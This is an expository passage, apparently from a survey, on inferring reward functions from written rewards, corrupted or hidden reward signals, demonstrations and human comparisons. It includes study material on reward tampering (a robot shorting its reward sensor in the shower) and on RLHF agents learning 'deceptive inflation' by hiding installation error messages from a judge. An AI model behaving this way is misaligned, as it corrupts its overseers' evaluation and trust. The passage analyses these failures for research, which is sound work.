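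Some ordinary preferences violate them. Suppose the walker wants one café visit and one park visit over a weekend, in either order, and the state records only which day it is. A reward function then gives each place one value for Saturday and one for Sunday. The returns of the two varied weekends, café then park and park then café, add up to the sum of all four values, and so do the returns of the two repetitive weekends. The varied weekends therefore can't both have higher returns than both repetitive ones. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove the general result with tasks of this form. Another of their examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is, on a grid where the state is the agent's position.

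Such cases are common in small environments. For each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked for each set whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

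Adding memory to the state solves the weekend problem, because a reward can favour variety if Sunday's state records what she did on Saturday. But memory also makes inference harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function over whole histories can explain any behaviour by assigning 1 to exactly the sequence that occurred. Even without memory, behaviour seldom reveals that the reward fails to express a preference for variety. Any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of +1 for each action it takes and −1 for any other. If she chooses the café on Saturday and the park on Sunday, an observer can fit a reward to the weekend perfectly and never discover that she wanted variety.

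Dislike of risk causes a similar difficulty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists would model this preference by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward function can reproduce the transformed return in general. If gamma is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory alike, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it cannot be a strictly concave function of the other. The difficulty arises because a cautious person's choice depends on what she has already received. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the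 opposite of what it received.

The proof covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that the dynamics make impossible. In the outing, the cautious walker reaches each place by only one route, so a special reward can match the square root of her return. With rewards of 1 for the café, 0.71 for the museum and 2.11 for coming home from a sunny park, her choices maximise expected return. The match would fail if she could visit both the café and the museum on the same afternoon, because these rewards would add up to 1.71 or a little less, while the square root of the combined return is at most 1.22.

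Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can express a trade-off between several objectives only if the trade-off is a weighted sum of them. Suppose she cares about enjoyment and exercise, and judges a policy by whichever it provides less of on average. The café provides 1 unit of enjoyment and no exercise, and a run provides the reverse. Each scores 0, while choosing between them with equal probability scores 0.5. A weighted sum can never score this mixture higher than both the café and the run. The same result excludes strict priorities, where one objective matters infinitely more than another, and goals of the form "as much enjoyment as possible, provided I get enough exercise", apart from trivial cases.

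Bowling and colleagues respond that constrained goals like the last one violate independence and continuity, so the hypothesis does not cover them. Whether the goals or the axioms are at fault depends on the case. If the walker tosses a coin for a single afternoon, she ends up with one of two outings she considers worthless, and her preference for tossing the coin is hard to defend. If she tosses it every afternoon for a year, she gets a balance of enjoyment and exercise, and the formalism looks too narrow.

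A reward also cannot easily express a wish about what remains possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it actually returns. For any one environment, some reward ranks policies according to this instruction, but no single reward does so in every environment.

### A written reward as evidence of the intended one

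The remaining premise is that the visible reward is the right one. People who write reward functions make mistakes, and they usually have particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat a written reward as an observation about what its designer wants. Their assumption is that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her true reward, in the environment she was thinking of. If w is the true reward, w' the written one and M that environment, then

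P(w' given w and M) is proportional to exp(beta × expected true return in M of the behaviour that w' produces).

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to the act of writing a reward, and beta measures how good the designer is at it. Bayes' rule turns it around:

P(w given w' and M) is proportional to P(w) × exp(beta × the same expected return) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the inference from favouring a w merely because it assigns high reward to all behaviour.

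Suppose the walker programs a machine to plan her afternoons during a winter when the park is closed. She writes 1 for the café and 0.5 for the museum and leaves everything to do with the park at 0. Assume the machine plans perfectly and she can choose only between favouring the café and favouring the museum. With beta at 1, she favours the café with probability 62 percent if her true returns are 1 and 0.5, and 38 percent if they are the other way round. The written reward raises the odds that she prefers the café from even to about 1.65 to 1. Any true value for the park gives the same probabilities, because the machine could not go there. The zero she wrote for the park is therefore no evidence of its true value, and a machine that optimises the written reward literally in spring will send her to the café, with a regret of 0.8.

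Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target across a grid. The designer expected terrain that was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and wrote a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava, which the designer had forgotten. The robot had no lava detector and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers. The experimenters fitted the written reward to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain. A robot that took this reward literally gave lava an arbitrary value and often drove into it. A robot that inferred a range of possible true rewards, and planned for the worst of them, largely avoided the lava. The task was much harder for every method when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because lava could then be mistaken for the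 target.

In a simpler version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The written reward used one sensor, but a reward that used the other would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

Planning for the worst case has two drawbacks. First, it requires a common reference point for the candidate rewards, because a reward function has no natural zero and the "worst" candidate changes with the choice of zero. The experimenters got the best results by measuring each candidate against the average behaviour in training. Second, it makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including good things. In spring, a cautious machine would keep the walker away from the park, just as the literal one does.

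One approach is to ask the designer more questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has her choose between candidate rewards, some deliberately poor. In tests with a simulated designer, this identified the true reward better and reduced regret in new environments. The method still infers nothing about a feature absent from the training environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by proposing new environments to the designer in which the plausible rewards lead to very different results. With a simulated designer and six random starting environments, it outperformed both using the original written reward and picking environments at random. Many of the useful environments were edge cases that a rule of thumb had rated as easy.

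### Reward signals corrupted on the way

Even if the designer has the right reward in mind, the agent may receive the wrong values. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corruption function that converts the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Random noise would average out over many visits, but the shower gives the same false reading every time. Unlike a visibly missing reward, the false reading also gives the agent no warning.

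Without some assumption about the corruption, the agent cannot learn the true reward. If every value r of a true reward function on a scale from 0 to 1 is replaced by 1 − r, some corruption function makes the reversed rewards produce the same readings as the originals. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and any gain in true reward in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

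Limiting corruption to a few states does not prevent high regret. When ten states could be corrupt and at most two are, regret can approach 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1, even for an agent that knows its readings may be false and tries to maximise the expected true reward. After seeing every reading, the agent settles on the state that seems best, but in one of the worlds that fit the readings, that state is corrupt and has a very low true reward. An agent that picks at random among many well-rewarded states can do better if they greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

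A more complete solution is to let the agent observe a state's reward from other states. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent can read both rewards from each. If it reads the same pair of rewards, 0 and 1, from both states, those are the true values, since a false pair would require both states to be corrupt. An agent that can read only the reward of the state it is in, and gets the same 0 and 1, can rule out only one of the four possible pairs. In general, the agent can learn the true reward function if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as can be corrupt, in which case the majority reading is correct.

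Watching a person who knows the true reward is one such source, because her choice of action is evidence about the states it leads to. An agent that already receives a reward for every step can therefore still learn from her behaviour. The majority vote works for faulty sensors, which mislead the agent only in certain places. Everitt and colleagues note that a person's own irrationality probably needs different assumptions. If she misjudges the park, her actions may carry the same error wherever the agent observes them.

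## Reward partly observable: gaps and known parts

An observer often knows some rewards and not others. Suppose a machine plans the walker's afternoons, and she rates each step on her phone from 0 to 3. She gives the café 1, the museum 0.5, entering the park 0, and coming home from the café or museum 0. Her phone is always dead when she gets home from the park, so the machine never receives the rating for that step, h. The true value of h is 2, and the park's return is 0.9h. The machine has to choose where to send her without this rating.

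### Rewards that exist but do not always show

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this situation. An ordinary Markov decision process, the environment, produces a reward after every action. A second process, the monitor, has its own states and actions and determines whether the agent sees the true reward, an altered one, or a symbol that means "no observation". The monitor also produces its own rewards, often a negative one for switching it on. In the outing, the charge of her phone is a monitor state and plugging it in is a monitor action. At every step the agent chooses both an environment action and a monitor action. It tries to maximize the discounted sum of both kinds of reward, including those it never sees.

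The environment's reward does not depend on the monitor. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is as bad as if the owner were home. A robot that once received a penalty for spilling can therefore apply the same penalty when nobody is watching.

Counting a missing reward as zero can make a harmful behavior look good. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C. The rewards for moving between B and C are +1 one way and −1 the other. Between A and B they are +2 and −10. The agent can ask to see any reward without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as 0, it learns to ask on the +2 steps and not on the −10 steps. Each round trip between A and B then appears to give a total reward of +2, when the true total is −8.

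Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling missing rewards on a grid of nine cells. The goal paid 1, some cells cost 10 in two of the three versions, and each monitored step cost 0.2. Each method settled on the same policy in all 100 runs:

- Agents that counted missing rewards as 0 walked through the penalty cells unmonitored.
- Agents that learned only from steps with a visible reward never stopped paying for monitoring. When a button controlled the monitor, they moved at random whenever it was off.
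- Two methods that kept separate values for environment and monitor rewards also failed in the button version.
- The last method averaged the rewards it had seen for each state and action, and used the average whenever a reward was missing. It found the best policy in all three versions.

The averaging method provably finds an optimal policy in a finite problem if the agent can reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other, each environment reward becomes visible at some point, and the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing. Learning still takes longer than it does for an agent that sees every reward, which learned up to twice as fast when rewards were noisy.

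Even when every reward can become visible, the agent has to explore to observe them. The earlier example with the coins and the button comes from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), which found that hiding positive and negative rewards half the time was enough to make optimistic agents settle on poor policies. The paper proposes an agent that ignores rewards while exploring. It repeatedly heads for the state and action it has tried least, and does so less often as it gains experience. This was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in all four environments and with each of the several kinds of monitor tested.

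### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

Exploring does not help if the walker's phone is flat every time. To classify such problems, Parisi and colleagues call two monitored processes indistinguishable when every sequence of observations has the same probability in both, whatever the agent does. A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in all the processes that the agent cannot distinguish from its own, and unsolvable otherwise. The extreme is the hopeless case mentioned earlier, in which the observations do not rule out any reward function, so any policy might be optimal.

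The outing with the missing rating is unsolvable, because the café is best if h is 0 but the park is best if h is 2. It is not hopeless, because the café is better than the museum for every value of h.

A gap can also be harmless. Suppose the machine had all the ratings except the museum's, plus the information that she never gives a museum more than 1.5. The park's return of 1.8 would then be the highest whatever the museum's rating, so the machine could solve the problem without seeing that reward.

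### Assuming the worst

For unsolvable problems that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best worst case:

choose the policy p that maximises the lowest J(p) over all reward functions the agent cannot rule out,

where J is the expected return. In practice, the agent plans as though every reward it can never see had the lowest possible value. The machine therefore sets h to 0, gives the park a return of 0 and sends the walker to the café. Her regret is 0.8. The machine will never discover the mistake, since the rating that would correct it never arrives.

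All the candidate reward functions share the observed rewards as a reference point, which the worst-case planner for written rewards lacked. The result still depends heavily on the lowest rating on the scale. If her ratings for trips home from the park ranged from 1.2 to 3, the worst case for the park would be 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and she would go there under the same rule.

Pessimism is also only one way to plan under uncertainty. With h between 0 and 3, the park's return lies between 0 and 2.7. Choosing the café could leave her up to 1.7 worse off than choosing the park, while choosing the park could leave her at most 1 worse off. A planner who had to pick one outing and wanted to limit the largest possible regret would pick the park. So would a planner who treated all values of h as equally likely, since the park's average return would be 1.35. Parisi and colleagues offer the pessimistic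 rule as a starting point and acknowledge that the right way to act under such uncertainty is disputed. The rule makes most sense where a hidden reward could be disastrous, which is not the case here.

The rule also makes learning harder. An optimistic agent would keep returning to rewards it can never see, while a pessimistic one might avoid a place before finding out that its reward is visible. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore seeks out unseen rewards in some episodes and assumes the worst about them in the rest. In the paper's experiments, the number of exploring episodes grows only logarithmically, so the agent follows the cautious policy in a growing share of episodes.

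The researchers tested this on a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards were never visible. The algorithm learned the pessimistic policy even when the monitor, while switched on, revealed rewards only 5 percent of the time. It needed 30 percent fewer steps when given a full description of that monitor in advance. The older method, which explores by heading for whatever it has tried least, kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards because nothing corrected its random initial guesses about them. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

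These results show that the algorithm reliably finds the pessimistic policy, but they are weaker evidence that the policy is good. The hidden cells in the grid had a reward of −10, so assuming the worst happened to be correct. In another example in the paper, an unseen path may lead to either a snake or a treasure chest, and the pessimistic policy takes gold bars instead, even if the path leads to the more valuable chest.

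### Filling the gap by resemblance

An agent can also guess a missing reward from similar cases. The classification above treats each state separately, so an agent that sees the reward in one state learns nothing about the reward in another. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* describes a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room and sees its rewards only in the left half. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. Strictly speaking, the problem is unsolvable, because plants on the right might need different treatment. But a neural network trained on rewards from the left half predicted those on the right almost equally well, with a ratio of 1.004 between its squared errors on the two sides. The robot watered the plants properly in both halves.

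The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti looked different to the robot, but nothing in its training linked the difference to a penalty. The error ratio rose above two billion, largely because the network made almost no error on the rewards it had seen.

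Training the robot to be cautious reduced this kind of mistake. The researchers showed it both plants and cacti in the left half and added unfamiliar plants on the right. They trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points, repeatedly drew ten of them, and improved the policy against the worst one or the worst five. The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, and the cautious robots gave it only a fifth as much water. They watered the familiar plants somewhat more than before. The estimate of four is imprecise (confidence interval 0.8 to 8), but the reduction was consistent.

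In the outing, relying on resemblance would mislead the machine. Coming home from either the café or the museum has a reward of 0. If the machine assumes that all trips home are alike, it sets h to 0 and makes the pessimist's choice, with the same regret of 0.8.

### A known reward added to an unknown one

So far the machine has only used ratings. It could also watch what she chooses, particularly if it knows part of the reward behind each choice. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who carries out many tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as one for parking a car in a tight space. The person also has a fixed reward that the observer does not know. It covers things she cares about in every task, such as leaving the neighbouring cars room to get out. She acts optimally for the sum of the two rewards.

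The easiest case is when the observer designs the tasks. Suppose the café's return is known to be 1, the park's is known to be between 0 and 2.7, and the machine can offer the walker café vouchers of known value. A voucher worth 0.35 raises the café's return to 1.35, the middle of the park's range. She still goes to the park, so the park is worth at least 1.35. A voucher worth 1.03 raises the café's return to 2.03, and this time she goes to the café, so the park is worth at most 2.03. She declines the next voucher, worth 0.69, which narrows the range to between 1.69 and 2.03. Each choice halves the range, so after ten offers it is less than 0.003 wide.

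Amin and colleagues estimate the unknown rewards of all states at once. In each state, a person can stay or move to a reference state with reward 0, and she stays only if the known and unknown rewards of her current state add up to at least 0. Their method adjusts the known rewards after each demonstration and finds every unknown reward to within epsilon after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/epsilon), regardless of the number of states.

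The known reward also sets the scale of the unknown reward. Doubling all her rewards would not change her choices among unpriced outings, but doubling only the unknown rewards, with the vouchers unchanged, would change which vouchers she accepts. Amin and colleagues prove that if two unknown reward functions depend only on the state and lead to the same optimal policies in every task, they can differ only by a constant.

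This works only if she values the known reward as the machine does. If a voucher is worth only half its face value to her, she switches to the café when the face value reaches 1.6 instead of 0.8. The machine then estimates the park's return at 2.6, and it can't detect the error from her choices between the park and the café.

Usually the observer cannot choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore consider a second protocol, in which tasks arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble:

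1. The machine sees the task's dynamics and its known reward, and proposes a policy.
2. The person accepts the policy if it falls short of the best one by no more than epsilon.
3. Otherwise the machine has made a mistake, and she demonstrates an optimal policy.

The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the unknown reward functions still possible, and plans with the one at its centre. After a mistake, her policy is better by the true reward, although it looked no better by the reward at the centre. This rules out everything on one side of a plane through the centre. The machine encloses the remaining half in the smallest ellipsoid that fits and continues. With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, and returns scaled to be averages per step, the number of mistakes is at most

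2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / epsilon).

The bound does not depend on the number of tasks. For ten unknown rewards and an epsilon of 0.1, it is about 1,065 mistakes, which is a lot for a person to correct. The number is high because each mistake is guaranteed to shrink the ellipsoid by only about 4 percent. A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but in the worst case any algorithm makes at least a number proportional to d × log(1/epsilon).

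The guarantee limits mistakes but does not ensure that the machine learns the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the machine can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more about the person. The reward at the centre is guaranteed to be within epsilon of the true one only when no possible task could produce another mistake. The protocol also relies on the person noticing when a policy falls short. Amin and colleagues reply that a shortfall she does not notice should not count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid surprising her, but less so if it is to learn her preferences, because people can misjudge what they do not see.

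### Rules as side information

An observer may know a rule that the behaviour must satisfy, rather than knowing part of the reward. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One example is to reach a target and return home without leaving the road. The algorithm looks for a reward function and a policy. The policy must earn the same expected return as the demonstrations under the inferred reward, have the highest causal entropy among such policies, and satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability.

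In simulations, including one of a wheeled robot, policies learned with a rule did better than those learned without one. The difference grew as the number of demonstrations fell, as expected if the rule supplies information that would otherwise have to come from the data.

A large enough unknown reward can outweigh a known one, as when she turns down a voucher, but no reward compensates for breaking a rule more often than the chosen probability allows. Suppose she has to be home before dark, and in winter a trip to the park would make her late. An observer who does not know about the rule will see her avoid the park all winter and conclude that she dislikes it. Knowing the rule prevents this false inference about h but does not give a value for h, so the observer has to wait until spring for evidence of whether she likes the park.

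### Seen rewards combined with choices

The machine can also learn about h from her ordinary choices, without vouchers or corrections. How much it learns depends on the behavioural model. If she is optimal and goes to the park, then 0.9h is at least 1, so h is at least 1.11. This one observation changes the pessimist's plan, because the park is now at least as good as the café for every remaining value of h. More visits to the park add no information under this model, and h could still be anywhere from 1.11 to 3.

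A Boltzmann-rational walker reveals more because she sometimes chooses the other places. Suppose the machine has estimated her odds accurately from a long record. She goes to the café 1.65 times as often as to the museum, which gives a beta of 1, as it did when every reward was known.

She goes to the park 2.23 times as often as to the café. With beta at 1,

exp(0.9h − 1) = 2.23, which gives 0.9h = 1.8 and h = 2.

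The machine has recovered the hidden rating h and sends her to the park, with no regret. It needed both the known ratings and the odds, because the known ratings contain no information about h and the odds give only beta times each difference in returns. Since the machine knows the difference in returns between the café and the museum, it can solve for beta and then for the park's return. It also needs gamma to get h from that return, though it could rank the three outings without gamma.

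The estimate is unreliable when the record is short. If she spends 58 of 100 afternoons at the park, 26 at the café and 16 at the museum, the same calculation gives an h of about 2.03. Moving two of the café visits to the museum raises it to 2.81, because beta depends on the small difference between the two less popular places. The ranking is much more reliable, since any positive beta ranks the park first as long as she goes there most often.

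The calculation also assumes that one beta describes all her choices and that she knows what coming home from the park is worth to her. If she chooses between the café and the museum on a whim but thinks carefully about the park, the beta estimated from the first choice is too low for the second, and the machine overestimates h.

When the reward is partly observable, inferences about her preferences rest partly on evidence and partly on assumption. Her ratings show that she prefers the café to the museum, and by how much. They also determine how she ranks every plan that involves only those two. But they show only that the park's return is between 0 and 2.7, so it could be her favourite outing or her least favourite. To rank the park more precisely, an observer must add an assumption, such as a worst case, a resemblance to other trips home or a model of how she chooses. Two observers who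 read the same ratings correctly can therefore attribute opposite preferences to her.

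## Demonstrators and judges who see only part of the situation

Suppose now that the park has a gate that is sometimes locked, and that the walker finds out only when she gets there. The park's return is 1.8 if the gate is open and 0 if it is locked, since she then turns round and goes home. The café always gives her 1. If she thinks the gate is open with probability q, setting off for the park has an expected return of 1.8q, so she goes only if q is above 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Otherwise she goes to the café. An observer who sees her there cannot tell from that visit alone whether she dislikes the park or expects to find it locked.

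### Inferring a reward from someone who acts on beliefs

Her situation is a partially observable Markov decision process: she receives only observations that depend on the hidden state. She acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation z, she updates it:

new belief in s' is proportional to P(z given s', a) × sum over s of [P(s' given s, a) × old belief in s].

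For example, she starts with a belief of 0.5 that the gate is open. From her window she hears children in the park on 80 percent of afternoons when it is open and 20 percent when it is locked. If she hears them, her belief rises to 0.8, the park's expected return is 1.44, and she goes. If she hears nothing, her belief falls to 0.2, the park's expected return is 0.36, and she chooses the café, although her reward function is the same.

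Choi and Kim's algorithms look for a reward function under which such a person's choices are optimal given her beliefs. The observer must supply the dynamics, the discount, her initial belief and the probability of each observation in each state. The observer also needs either her complete policy or recordings that pair her actions with her observations. This requirement is hard to meet because most records of behaviour contain what people did but not what they saw beforehand. An observer who records that she went to the café on Tuesday, but not whether she heard the children, cannot reconstruct what she believed.

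In spoken dialogue systems, designers can estimate from recorded conversations how callers behave and how often the system mishears them. They usually set the rewards by hand, adjusting the value of a successful call and the penalties for a failed call and for each clarifying question until the system behaves well. If experts have already written a good dialogue policy, inverse reinforcement learning can recover a reward function that fits it.

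The computation is harder when the demonstrator sees only part of the situation. If she can see the state, a finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies to compare with hers. If she can't, policies depend on beliefs about the state, which vary continuously, so there are infinitely many to compare. Choi and Kim compare her policy only with policies that depart from it by one step, and only at a sample of the beliefs she reaches. Their small example has two actions, two observations and a policy with two memory states, which leaves 16 alternatives, and a theorem from the planning literature reduces these to four. Every reward function that makes her policy optimal passes these tests, but some that don't may also pass.

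### How a wrong belief becomes a wrong reward

Suppose the gate is open on 80 percent of afternoons, but after some unlucky trips she believes it is open on only 40 percent. She is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer knows that beta is 1. From how often she sets off for the park, the observer can work out that she expects a return of 0.72 from the trip, which is her belief times the value of an open park (0.4 × 1.8). An observer who thinks her belief is 0.8 divides 0.72 by 0.8 and estimates the value of an open park at 0.9. A machine that uses this estimate will send her to the café even when it can see that the gate is open, with a regret of 0.8. An observer who assumes a belief of 0.2 would overestimate the value at 3.6.

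More data would not expose the mistake, because a belief of 0.8 with a value of 0.9 predicts the same choices as a belief of 0.4 with a value of 1.8. The problem is general, because the discount, the rewards and the beliefs about the dynamics contain more unknowns than there are choice probabilities that an observer can measure. With 10 states and 3 actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321 unknowns and 20 measurable probabilities.

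Economists often fill this gap by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and in the outing it produces the wrong value of 0.9. Wrong assumptions about the discount or her rationality can distort the reward similarly. The observer needs other evidence of her beliefs, even if it is only her answer when asked whether the park is likely to be open.

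### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer, contrary to what the discussion above suggests. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test is negative, so that decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs public health against personal freedom. When a traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people may disagree, and their decisions show how they weigh the two.

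The same is true of the gate. When the walker can see whether it is open, she goes to the park if it is and to the café if it is not, whether an open park is worth 1.1 times as much as the café or 100 times as much. When she is unsure, how likely the gate must be to be open before she switches from the café to the park depends on how much better the park is. If she switches at a probability of 0.56, then 0.56 times the value of an open park equals the value of the café, so an open park is worth about 1.8 times as much.

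Laidlaw and Russell study single decisions with two options, where the right option depends on something the decision maker cannot see. They show that the four possible costs reduce to one number, c. An optimal decision maker chooses the first option when the probability that it is right is at least

c = cost of wrongly choosing it / (that cost + cost of wrongly rejecting it).

The walker loses the café's return of 1 if she goes to a locked park and 0.8 if she misses an open one, so c is 1/1.8. The point at which she switches determines only the ratio of these two losses. If annoyance at the locked gate lowered that return to −0.2, she would switch at 0.6, and an observer who still assumed a return of 0 would estimate the open park's return as 1.67 instead of 1.8.

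To estimate c, the observer picks any threshold that agrees with all the recorded decisions. The estimate is within e of the truth with probability at least 1 − d if the number of decisions is at least

log(2/d) / (p × e),

where p measures how often the decision maker faces probabilities close to her threshold. Suppose the walker's belief about the gate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes p equal to 1. Then 74 afternoons are enough to locate the switch to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, which puts the value of the open park between about 1.65 and 1.98. If she is near the threshold only a tenth as often, the formula asks for 738. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If all her decisions are clear-cut, p is 0 and no number of them is enough.

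The method also works for some people who decide badly. An emergency doctor might diagnose heart attacks from blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the other tests. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer must also infer this, the number grows with 1/e² instead of 1/e, and the inference needs a further technical condition. Laidlaw and Russell point out that when a decision is clear, people can go wrong only by slipping at random or by consistently choosing the wrong option, and neither describes a competent doctor under pressure. They also suggest comparing a doctor's thresholds for insured and uninsured patients, because different thresholds would mean that the doctor weighs the same mistakes differently in the two groups.

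These results, in which uncertainty helps the observer, do not contradict the earlier example of the wrong belief, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities. If the walker believes the gate is half as likely to be open as it really is, the true probability would have to be 1.11, which is impossible, for her belief to reach the 0.56 at which she switches. She would therefore never go to the park, and the observer would conclude that it is worth no more than the café. The method also assumes that she maximises expected return. If she is cautious and values each outcome at the square root of its return, she switches at about 0.75, and the observer underestimates the value of the open park as 1.34.

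### Judges who see only part of the behaviour

People also give evidence of their preferences by judging what others do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, a person compares pairs of trajectories, an algorithm fits a reward function to the comparisons, and a policy is trained to maximise that reward. The usual model of the person's choices is again the Boltzmann rule, applied to the returns of the two trajectories. If the judge sees everything and the observer knows beta, the choice probabilities determine the difference between any two returns, and so every trajectory's return up to one shared added constant. This is enough to find the best policy.

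Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the case where the judge sees only part of each trajectory. They assume that the judge forms a belief about what happened and compares trajectories by their expected returns under that belief. An algorithm that ignores this learns how good each trajectory looks to the judge. As before, J is the true expected return of a policy, and Jobs is its expected return as estimated by the judge. Training selects the policy with the highest Jobs if comparisons are unlimited and observations depend only on the state.

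The judge can overestimate some trajectories and underestimate others. Averaged over the trajectories that a policy produces,

Jobs − J = overestimation − underestimation.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it increases both the overestimation and J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the underestimation but also lowers J, meaning that it informs the judge better but performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends her weekly meeting proving how hard she worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

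At least one of the two must occur whenever training selects a policy that is not truly the best, unless the truly best policy also has the highest Jobs. The selected policy then has a higher Jobs and a lower J than the best one, so Jobs minus J is larger. This is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower than under the best policy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same result as an inequality, in which this difference grows by at least as much as the true return falls.

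### A worked example with hidden error messages

In one example from Lang and colleagues, a software agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The judge sees only the log. Success gives a total return of 11, and a failure with an error message gives −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure gives −5 because the judge dislikes concealment. Stopping after installing the drivers gives 1.

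A hidden failure and a decision to stop produce the same log, with no mention of CUDA. If the judge thinks the two are equally likely, they expect a return of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 from such a log. The table compares this case, where the installation has a 50 percent chance of success, with one where success is unlikely and the judge is 90 percent sure that a log like this comes from a hidden failure.

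| Plan after installing the drivers | 50% success: true return | 50% suspicion: judge's estimate | 10% success: true return | 90% suspicion: judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

With the less suspicious judge, the agent learns to hide errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates this plan by 1.5, and the regret is 0.5. With the more suspicious judge, the agent should stop, but it learns to attempt the installation with errors showing because stopping looks to this judge like a hidden failure. This is called overjustification, and its regret is 3.5.

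A judge who knew that the agent always hides its errors would read every silent log as a failure and correctly estimate that plan's value as 3. In general, Jobs equals J if the judge knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about the environment. But such a judge could work out the policy's value without any logs.

### When feedback still determines the returns

An algorithm could instead take the judge's limited view into account. Suppose the walker uses a machine to plan her father's afternoons, and she values his outings as she values her own, at 1, 0.5 and 1.8. She sees only the photographs he sends. She can recognise the café, but a photograph of a bench could come from the park or the museum garden, which she thinks are equally likely. Her comparisons show that a bench photograph is worth 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15 to her if the café is worth 1.

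Even a machine given her beliefs can infer only this average from her comparisons. Returns of 1.8 for the museum and 0.5 for the park would lead to the same comparisons, and a machine that adopted them would send her father to the museum, with a regret of 1.3. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under every belief the judge might form. The feedback determines the return function up to a constant exactly when the only such change is zero.

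Now suppose he sometimes sends a photograph of ducks, which she thinks comes from the park with probability 0.8 and the museum garden with probability 0.2. Her comparisons give this photograph a value of 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.54. The machine then has two equations for two unknown returns, and solving them gives 1.8 for the park and 0.5 for the museum. This works because her beliefs about where he was differ enough between the two photographs, even though neither photograph shows his location for certain.

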